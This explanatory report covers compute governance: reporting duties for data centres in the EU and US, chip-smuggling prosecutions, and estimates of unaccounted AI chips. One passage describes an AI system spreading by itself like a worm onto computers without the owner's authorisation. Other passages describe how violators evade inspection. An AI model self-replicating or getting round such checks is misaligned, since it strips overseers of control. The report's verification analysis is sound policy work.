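# Hidden compute: concealing where AI hardware is and how it is powered, and how governments could find it

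## What is hidden compute, and why does it matter where AI hardware is?

Hidden compute is AI hardware that the responsible authority does not know about and that its holder wants to keep secret. The idea comes from compute governance, a branch of AI policy that tries to regulate the most capable AI systems through the machines that train and run them. "Compute" means computing capacity, or the amount of computation someone has done with it. The wider term "unaccounted compute" covers chips whose owner or location outsiders cannot establish, whether or not anyone is hiding them.

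A regulator who does not know where the chips are can do little with such rules, as the European Union's AI Act illustrates. Under Article 51, in the Commission's consolidated text, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer counts the operations and, under Article 52, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission has had powers to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and the procedural rules on EUR-Lex cover its demands for access to a model. It must address each demand to a provider, so a developer who sends no notification and trains in a data centre unknown to the Commission will not receive one.

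Inspectors also need an address. An export licence is no longer effective once the buyer has secretly shipped the goods on, and a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), described advanced chips "legally sold abroad but later diverted to China" as a recurring problem for the United States. Even an order to shut down depends on knowing where the hardware is. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, note that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. Shutdown is therefore very reliable, but only once someone has found the facility.

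### Chips, operations and thresholds

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for high-end chips of the kind data centres use, which excludes the processors in phones and laptops. The usual reference chip is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. It draws up to 700 watts and, according to Nvidia's product page, performs about 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) operations a second.

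A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, and chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A single H100 running at its full rated speed would take more than 300 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand of them would take about twelve days, or a few weeks at the lower speeds that training runs achieve in practice.

Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research group Epoch AI, estimates who holds the world's AI hardware. It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100e. The conversion is rough. Epoch AI warns that chips also differ in memory and software stability, and that the figure is most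 accurate for training.

A data centre is the facility that houses such chips, and it can hold several clusters, which are the computing equipment inside it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100e needs about 10 megawatts of power. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a whole facility draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which would give 14 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, so the 10-megawatt figure is little better than an order-of-magnitude estimate. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025.

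A compute threshold is the amount of computation, or the number of chips, above which a rule applies. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the total computation that went into one model. Some proposals for international agreements also limit processing speed, and their thresholds vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would begin monitoring at 16 H100s. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated would begin regulating at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s.

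Whether a limit is set in FLOP/s or total FLOP affects how much finding a site helps to enforce it. Speed depends on the installed hardware, so an inspector who has found the site and counted the chips can apply a FLOP/s limit immediately. Total FLOP depends on what the chips did over weeks or months, and a developer can reach the same total on a smaller site by running it for longer.

### Why regulators turned to hardware

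Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, research institutes and universities, made the case early. They started with the inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms, compute, and skilled people to combine them. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is published. Governments have often failed to restrict information, as the United States did when it tried to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Skilled people are hard to count, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control them.

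AI chips have four important features that follow from their physical nature and the way companies make them. They are detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them in large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. They are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can deny it to others, and two users cannot have the same capacity at the same time. They are quantifiable, because an official can count them and look up their specifications. Finally, very few firms can make them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, just three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Ownership is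 also concentrated, though less so. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025.

The UN board, a group of independent scientists whose brief does not state UN policy, repeated these four points and added another before them, that frontier AI requires compute. It noted that the computation used to train frontier AI had roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

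The main weakness in this case is that developers might learn to train a dangerous system on a few hundred chips, and it would then hardly matter that large sites are conspicuous. Sastry and colleagues conceded that specialised models, for instance in military use, might pose serious risks with little compute, and they proposed leaving small-scale computing unregulated. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) go further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. They consider it probably unviable to prevent a given capability indefinitely, because chips get faster, factories make more of them and algorithms become more efficient. In their view, oversight of large-scale compute lets governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This aim is more modest and more defensible than permanent control, but it still requires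 that nobody reach the frontier undetected.

### Location does not reveal use

An authority that had found every large data centre in the world would still not know what was running in them, because the same hardware can switch between answering customers' questions and training a new model. Sastry and colleagues point out that to identify the models in a data centre, someone would have to get its owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which would reduce privacy. Ownership records help only a little. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so a register of owners would list those companies as the owners of the rented hardware.

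Baker and colleagues write of a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining its use. In their framework, a state or company can conceal large-scale work by leaving it out of the report on a declared data centre, or by doing it in a data centre that it never declared. Finding buildings only helps with undeclared data centres. A rational violator would choose whichever route is less likely to be discovered, so the whole system is about as strong as its weaker check. If a government became excellent at finding sites but stayed poor at checking workloads, violators would mostly move their work into sites it already knew about.

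Knowing where a chip is does not by itself give anyone the means to act. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to establish where exported AI chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) pointed out that the bill would not allow anyone to switch off a chip found in the wrong country. To do that, the authorities would need the cooperation of the country where the chip is, or some other form of pressure.

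### Four kinds of concealment

Discussions of secret data centres often conflate very different situations. In this report, a site that the public cannot locate does not count as hidden if the competent authority can get the answer by asking. Much of the hardware that outsiders cannot locate is probably unlisted for ordinary commercial reasons. Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of the world's AI compute to a residual category of "Other" owners, and its map of large sites covers only a minority of the estimated stock. Companies and governments can also have legitimate reasons to keep sites private. The UN board observed that even basic facts such as location or capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information. Baker and colleagues note that an adversary might use a list of sites to choose military targets, but also that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where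 their nuclear bases were.

Smuggling deceives the authority that licensed the export. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025): a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Policy papers call this diversion. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A diverted chip may end up in an ordinary commercial data centre that the local government knows about, but the US government cannot link that data centre to the serial number of a chip it last recorded in, for example,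 Kuala Lumpur.

Renting chips is different from hiding them, although news reports tend to mention the two together. Some Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips that are at their recorded locations in data centres abroad. This may defeat the purpose of an export control, but a location check would find nothing wrong.

A state that runs an undeclared site in breach of an international agreement is a harder problem than a smuggler, because it commands the customs officers and police whom a smuggler has to get past. It can also close its airspace to survey aircraft and intimidate potential whistleblowers. This case is still hypothetical, because no agreement limiting frontier AI development is in force, but most of the technical literature on detection is written with it in mind. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague et al., 2026) discusses "dark compute" that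 states might deploy to evade restrictions, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats covert projects as a separate category with its own list of detection methods.

In the remaining case, the hardware is not hidden, but an AI system runs on it without the owner's authorisation. Thieves may have copied the model and installed it on someone else's computers, or the system may have spread by itself. Sastry and colleagues raised both possibilities in 2024, and presented the second as something future models might become able to do, like a computer worm. They stressed that a single copy of a model needs relatively little compute, which makes it extremely difficult to tell which computers are running one. Every machine involved could be registered at the right address and under the right owner. It falls to the machines' operators to remove the system once they notice it,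 and Sastry and colleagues suggest that unusual energy or compute use might reveal it. Satellites and chip registers are almost no help here, and evidence about rogue AI systems should not be taken as evidence about secret data centres.

### Three tasks of enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the technical work of an agreement between states into three tasks, building on a grouping in Scher and colleagues' proposal. First, authorities must ensure that newly made chips go only into monitored facilities. This task succeeds if all new chips above the threshold enter monitored sites. Second, authorities must find the chips that already exist outside such facilities and bring them under monitoring or dismantle them. This succeeds if no facility above the threshold remains unknown. Third, they must prevent violations at the monitored facilities, which succeeds if none of the facilities breaks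 the rules.

The paper considers two of these tasks solvable in principle. At monitored sites, inspectors, cameras, power meters and checks on the chips can do the routine work, and if doubts persist, someone can shut the site down. New chips come from so few factories that monitors can follow each one from fabrication to installation, and in the worst case governments can halt production. These claims rest on reasoning rather than trials. The paper leaves aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and does not explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the equipment for monitored sites, much of which nobody has yet built or stress-tested. They expect a determined state to get around the technical checks until research advances considerably. Shutting a site down as a last resort partly addresses that worry,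 but it could idle hardware that nobody was misusing.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding existing hidden chips to be the first task to fail, because small sites look more and more like ordinary buildings. How much searching is needed depends on how well new chips are tracked. If every chip made after an agreement takes effect goes into a monitored facility, hidden sites cannot use new production to grow or replace old chips. Inspectors then have a fixed stock to find, the undeclared chips that existed when the agreement took effect. If some new chips escape tracking, inspectors have to keep searching indefinitely for a quantity that may be rising.

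Good tracking would not end the problem. Thieves could still take chips in transit, and smaller thefts become worthwhile as thresholds fall. The authors judge a secret chip factory infeasible today, though this would be less clear if older, simpler chips one day sufficed. The importance of a fixed hidden stock also changes over time. A hoard of 100,000 H100e would have equalled OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2023, but only about 6 per cent of it two years later. Although such a stock shrinks relative to the frontier, it can be put to more dangerous uses as better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

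This makes the start date of the records especially important. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100e during 2025, so more than three-quarters of the year-end total was new that year. The proportion will be different for the world as a whole, because OpenAI rents most of its hardware and has grown faster than most. But wherever the stock is growing at a similar pace, a register that opens a year earlier would include a large share of the chips that investigators would otherwise have to find. The United States may soon have the beginnings of such a register for its exports. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which would require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a mechanism for tracking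 their location or monitoring inventory.

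## What must data-centre owners disclose today, and why do they keep locations secret?

Most reporting duties for data centres come from energy law. Through them, some governments learn where the buildings are and how much electricity they use, but very little about the chips inside or who is using them. Owners tend to resist publication even where they accept reporting, and some of their reasons are good.

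### Attack and sabotage

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The company said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates had been "directly struck" and that a drone had landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Two of the three zones into which AWS divides its Emirati data centres went offline, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* (Tom's Hardware). The article cites the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, 2026). A month later, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report of another damaging strike in Bahrain, one day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards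 had threatened US companies.

Data centres are easy to disable. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by knocking out its cooling, transformers or generators. The paper also lists sabotage and theft of AI models by insiders among the risks. Reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones. An owner who cannot afford to fortify a site can still keep its location secret.

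Secrecy does little to protect the largest sites. Brookings itself calls data centres "costly to conceal", and Iran evidently knew where its targets were. Keeping an address secret should help more at small sites, and against saboteurs who have no satellites or intelligence service. Iranian state media claimed that the Guards had picked the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence work. If that is true, a list of who uses each data centre may need more protection than a list of addresses.

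### Competitors, landowners and neighbours

A competitor who knew a new site's installed power and opening date could estimate when its user would gain compute, and how much. When the EU was designing its reporting scheme, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for the technology industry, asked for protection of confidential business information and for the erasure of all reported data within two years. Erasure would not harm the owners, since old figures lose their commercial value, but it would destroy the records an investigator needs to notice an unexplained change in a site's consumption.

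Developers have a simpler motive for secrecy while they are buying land, because a seller who learns that the buyer is a large technology company can ask for more. That motive ends with the sale, but the wish to avoid local opposition lasts longer. Brookings reports that some US counties already have moratoriums on new data centres and that some state legislatures are advancing statewide ones. A company comparing several towns may also want to avoid provoking opposition in those it won't choose. Noël is more critical, and argues in *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, written for the campaign group Public Citizen, that companies conceal their plans until they have the permits and subsidies, when residents can no longer do much about them.

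Developers usually keep projects secret through non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts in which local officials promise not to tell the public about a project. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* cites a count from Virginia, where 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed one. In Wisconsin, four of seven major projects began under NDAs, and some officials knew of proposals more than a year before the public did, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026). Hermantown, Minnesota, referred to a campus of more than 200 acres as "Project Loon". The project's power use, water use and the company behind it were still secret when it reached the permitting stage, according to Route Fifty (2025).

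A national regulator could still ask the officials who signed, but it would first need to know which town to ask and have the legal power to override the contract.

Attempts to ban these NDAs have mostly failed. By August 2026, lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills, but only Delaware's had cleared the legislature (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). A Minnesota House committee voted down a bill after business groups testified (Minnesota Women's Press, *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving*). In North Dakota, Governor Armstrong objected that a ban covering industrial projects would let the Bank of North Dakota promise confidentiality to a farm that wanted a loan but not to an ethanol plant (News From The States, 2026). Pima County, Arizona, instead makes every NDA expire 90 days before the county votes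 on a project, according to the AI Now Institute. The developer can negotiate and buy land in private, but the secrecy ends while residents can still influence the decision.

### What the EU collects

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to every data centre whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 500 H100 chips. It would therefore cover a site at a proposed treaty threshold of 1,000 chips, but not a site at the lower proposed thresholds of 100 or 16.

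Each year the operator must send a report to a European database. The report lists the data centre's owner and operator, municipality, month of opening, floor area, installed power and energy use for the year, including energy generated on site. Operators also rate their servers on a standard performance benchmark, but the form has no field for the number or model of AI chips or for the identity of customers. Where customers install their own machines in a shared building, the regulation allows the operator to collect their figures through an anonymous internal system.

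The Commission can see every return, and each member state can see those from its own territory, but both must keep individual returns confidential. The public gets national and EU totals, averages, and a count of sites by size. The top size class starts at 10 megawatts, so the count doesn't distinguish a 12-megawatt site from a 1,000-megawatt campus. EUDCA, the European data-centre association, points out that the underlying directive requires operators to publish much of this information themselves, while the regulation treats it as commercially confidential. In its view, each member state must decide which approach to follow.

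A second regulation would make somewhat more information public. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) reports that the Commission announced it on 21 September 2026 and that the European Parliament and the Council have two months to scrutinise it. By 15 August 2027 the database is to issue an efficiency label for each data centre that reports. In the March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), the label shows the site's name, operator, location and size class. According to Engadget's *EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water use*, the label will not show total electricity use.

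The same draft replaces the municipality with a statistical region, typically home to between 150,000 and 800,000 people, in the confidential return as well as on the label. The Commission would therefore know less precisely where each data centre is than it does now. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) identifies new indicators for nuclear energy as the main change between the draft and the final text, which suggests that the final text kept the vaguer location. The draft also removes the figures on incoming and outgoing data traffic, which might have helped to distinguish a training cluster from a site that serves customers.

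Data centres that work exclusively for a member state's defence or civil protection do not have to report, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). The exemption is understandable, but it means the scheme would do little to help find a secret government project.

### What the United States collects

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, says no source comprehensively measures data centres' energy use. In March 2026 it launched three voluntary pilot studies, for which it identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). In November it proposed an annual national survey, Form EIA-872, for every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment.

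Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes the official notice, in which EIA expects 1,400 respondents and a first survey in 2027. The notice does not specify whether answering would be compulsory, although EIA's administrator had earlier told Congress in a letter, quoted by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), that he planned a mandatory survey. EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a federal law that protects the confidentiality of statistical data. That law also generally restricts the use of such data to statistical purposes, so an agency enforcing AI rules could not simply use the survey responses to look for violators.

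Utilities may become a second source of information. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), citing the legal news site JD Supra, reports that federal regulators have approved a requirement for utilities to enter customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. Such a register would miss sites with less than roughly 50,000 H100e and sites with no grid connection. But because the utility files the report, a data-centre owner could not stay off the register by not reporting.

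Building and air-pollution permits reveal more about individual sites. They can give an address, and a permit for gas turbines gives some idea of the power supply. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI combines permits with satellite images to map large data centres. But access to permits varies between states and localities, and even a well-documented site may have an unknown user, because AI companies sometimes keep their rental deals secret. Records for one site can also be spread across states. The AI company xAI put turbines for its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis across the border in Mississippi, so someone checking only Tennessee's permits would not have found them.

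The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a bill before Congress, would require AI facilities above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency each year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The reports would be public except for confidential commercial information, which could include much of what an overseer wants to know.

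Training runs and large clusters have been subject to separate reporting rules. The EU's AI Act requires a notice about a model, but the notice does not reveal every building where the model was trained. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of very large clusters. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

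### Public register or confidential file?

A public register has a great advantage over a confidential one because anybody can notice what is missing from it. A neighbour, journalist or foreign government that comes across a large building using a lot of power can check whether its owner has declared it. If the register is confidential, only officials can check, and somebody has to tell them about the building first.

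The drawback of a public list is that attackers can read it too. How much it would tell them depends on the site. A gigawatt campus has probably been in the newspapers, and its operator's name and region would be enough to find it. A small, unmarked data centre gains much more from staying off the list, but small sites are also the hardest for investigators to find by other means. Publishing only the county or region, as Texas and the EU have both considered, does not remove this conflict, because small sites would stay hidden from investigators as well as attackers, while large ones would still be easy to find.

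Texas offers a test of the alternative, confidential reporting. On the governor's instructions, ERCOT, which runs most of the state's power grid, sent a survey of over 250 questions to the developers of more than 400 data-centre projects. ERCOT said it would publish only aggregate results, and 95 per cent of the projects responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT then asked for permission to publish individual answers on energy, water, noise and GPS coordinates. By 3 December, six projects had indicated that they were willing. ERCOT suspected that developers were reluctant partly because of the coordinates, and offered to publish the county instead.

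The gap between 95 per cent and six projects is strong evidence that owners will tell an authority things they do not want the public to know, but weaker evidence that confidential reporting would expose a hidden site. ERCOT sent its survey to projects it already knew about, so someone running a secret data centre would not have received it. Most developers also need a connection to ERCOT's grid, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

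A confidential register could still narrow the search if it held the right information and the authority could use it. Existing schemes are far from this. In the EU, for example, the Commission enforces the AI Act and has access to the energy database, so it could in principle compare a developer's claims with the list of large sites. But the energy returns do not name the developer renting the machines or count the chips, and the regulation that requires them has no provision for using them to enforce AI law. An overseer would need exact addresses, chip counts and the names of major tenants, together with utility records to check them against. A register that complete would be an attractive target for attackers, and a single successful theft would expose the whole list.

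Confidential reporting to a national government also does nothing to reassure other countries. A government running an undeclared site is unlikely to report it, and rival states cannot read the register to check.

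## How much AI compute is already unaccounted for?

No government publishes a register of AI chips, so outsiders have to start from sales. They estimate how many chips manufacturers have delivered, match as many as they can to an owner, and then look for the buildings where the chips are installed. The count gets less complete at each step.

### From factory to owner to site

Epoch AI puts the worldwide total delivered so far at about 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten quote this as a number of "chips", but the unit is almost certainly the H100-equivalent (H100e), because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100e. The number of physical chips would be quite different. For example, the ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down to comply with US export rules,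 and that these are together equivalent to only 224,000 H100e.

| | Million H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered worldwide | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, some known and some unknown | 3.36 | 17% |
| In data centres that Epoch AI has mapped (overlaps with the rows above) | about 3.0 | 15% |

The 15 per cent in the last row is the share of the world's AI compute that Epoch AI had found by November 2025. People sometimes misquote it as the hidden share. Calling the other 85 per cent hidden would also be wrong, because Epoch AI looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources. Even if the named companies own every chip it mapped, they own another 12.7 million H100e, or 63 per cent of the world total, outside the mapped sites. Most of that is probably in ordinary cloud data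 centres whose addresses a regulator could ask for. Some of it may not have been in a data centre yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips start work between six weeks and six months after Nvidia books their sale.

The 3.36 million H100e under "other owners" are more of a problem. Some belong to smaller companies that Epoch AI can name, and the rest to owners it cannot. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. That estimate is very loose, but even one per cent of the 3.36 million H100e, running at full rated speed, would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three and a half days.

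This row probably includes smuggled chips too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, describes nearly 300,000 H100e as roughly a quarter of what China has legally imported or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.1 or 1.2 million. The table lists 1.12 million for China, so the Chinese row seems to exclude smuggled chips. The last recorded buyer of a smuggled chip tends to be a little-known company in Southeast Asia, which would normally be counted among the "others".

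### Two cases of alleged diversion

The largest prosecution so far is the March 2026 case against three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but it is widely believed to be Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that from about October 2023 the three conspired to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. On paper, the customer was a company in Southeast Asia, which bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went on to China in unmarked boxes between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

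The US Commerce Department sent an officer to check. Prosecutors allege that the officer was shown thousands of non-working dummy servers in a warehouse, with labels taken from the real machines, which had already left for China. An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers can therefore miss that the chips have been moved, which is one reason for the interest in chips that can prove their own location.

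One of the three defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. Sun's plea does not establish how many chips reached China.

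The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's own checks of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 is the basis for the suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, but it could include hardware in storage or in transit.

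The US government has investigated Megaspeed since 2024. According to a joint statement with the Commerce Department (Department of Justice, 2026), investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, and US agents visited the company with Singaporean police the same month. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, but the statement announced no charges. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, so the company needs a licence to buy US technology and will probably not get one (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). As Raj points out in *Explained*, the department cited a risk of diversion but did not claim to have established that any had happened.

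Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Singapore's police investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive over suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

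These two cases account for most of the chip smuggling that has been publicly alleged. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions adds up to about 282,000 H100e, of which Supermicro accounts for roughly 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, or 89 per cent between them. The next largest case involves about 10,000.

### How much has reached China?

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. The estimate combines two models, one starting with chips that disappeared on their way to legitimate buyers and the other with the traders who sell such chips inside China. Every smuggled chip should be both diverted and resold, so the two models should give the same total.

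The diversion model starts with public allegations covering 282,000 H100e and reduces that figure to allow for claims that are false, exaggerated or about chips that never arrived. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers were diverted to China, and allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips were. It also applies a general discount because it assumes that reports of this kind are about 80 per cent accurate. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have probably uncovered.

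Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 per cent, influenced by estimates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that drug smuggling would be a worse comparison, since a chip smuggler who gets caught leaves financial records of earlier deals. The main text gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60. The footnote probably matches the model. It gives a median of 24.5 per cent, which is the median of a lognormal distribution with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 60, and Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions elsewhere in the study.

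The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If the public allegations were all true and represented 80 per cent of the total, smugglers would have moved about 350,000 H100e. At 60 per cent the total is 470,000, at 25 per cent it is 1.1 million, and at 10 per cent it is 2.8 million, more than twice what China has bought legally and produced itself. With the discounts applied, Epoch AI's diversion model has a median of 530,000, about half of what the raw allegations would give at a 25 per cent detection rate.

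The result also depends heavily on each of the few large cases. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse in Malaysia, the raw total at 25 per cent detection would fall by more than 400,000 H100e. Using a single detection rate also assumes that a $2.5 billion scheme is no more likely to be discovered than a college student selling six chips, another case on Epoch AI's list. If big schemes are easier to notice, multiplying the two biggest by four overstates how much remains undiscovered.

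The resale model avoids that problem but relies on wide ranges for the number of vendors and how many chips each sells. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so traders advertise and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI follows an earlier study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and assumes that 38 to 150 vendors each sold 204 to 12,000 chips in 2024. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives just under 120,000 chips for the year. Epoch AI then scales its total up because it thinks only about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such traders.

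The estimate of the number of vendors is fairly well supported, but the range for sales per vendor spans a factor of almost 60 and is based on a handful of interviews. For April to July 2025, when the United States blocked sales of the H20, the model allows for even larger traders because the Financial Times reported one reseller with sales of almost $400 million. The resale model's median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

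Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. The combined estimate has a lower bound of 290,000, which is higher than the lower bound of either model (180,000 and 230,000). Averaging narrows the range in this way only if the models' errors are unrelated, but the models share some evidence. Epoch AI notes that the servers in the Financial Times report may be among those in the Supermicro indictment. It also considers it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, which seems too confident because that figure is well inside both models' ranges.

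The other published estimates are somewhat lower:

| Smuggled into China, H100e (90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Total to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

CNAS's original estimate was about 140,000 chips. Epoch AI converts this to 103,000 H100e because many of the chips were older A100s, while ChinaTalk counts each chip as one H100e. Much of the remaining gap between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also comes from different assumptions about the mix of chips. Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which is roughly two and a half times as fast as the H100.

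The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its model of resale on the CNAS method. A single news event can also change an estimate substantially, as when ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment appeared.

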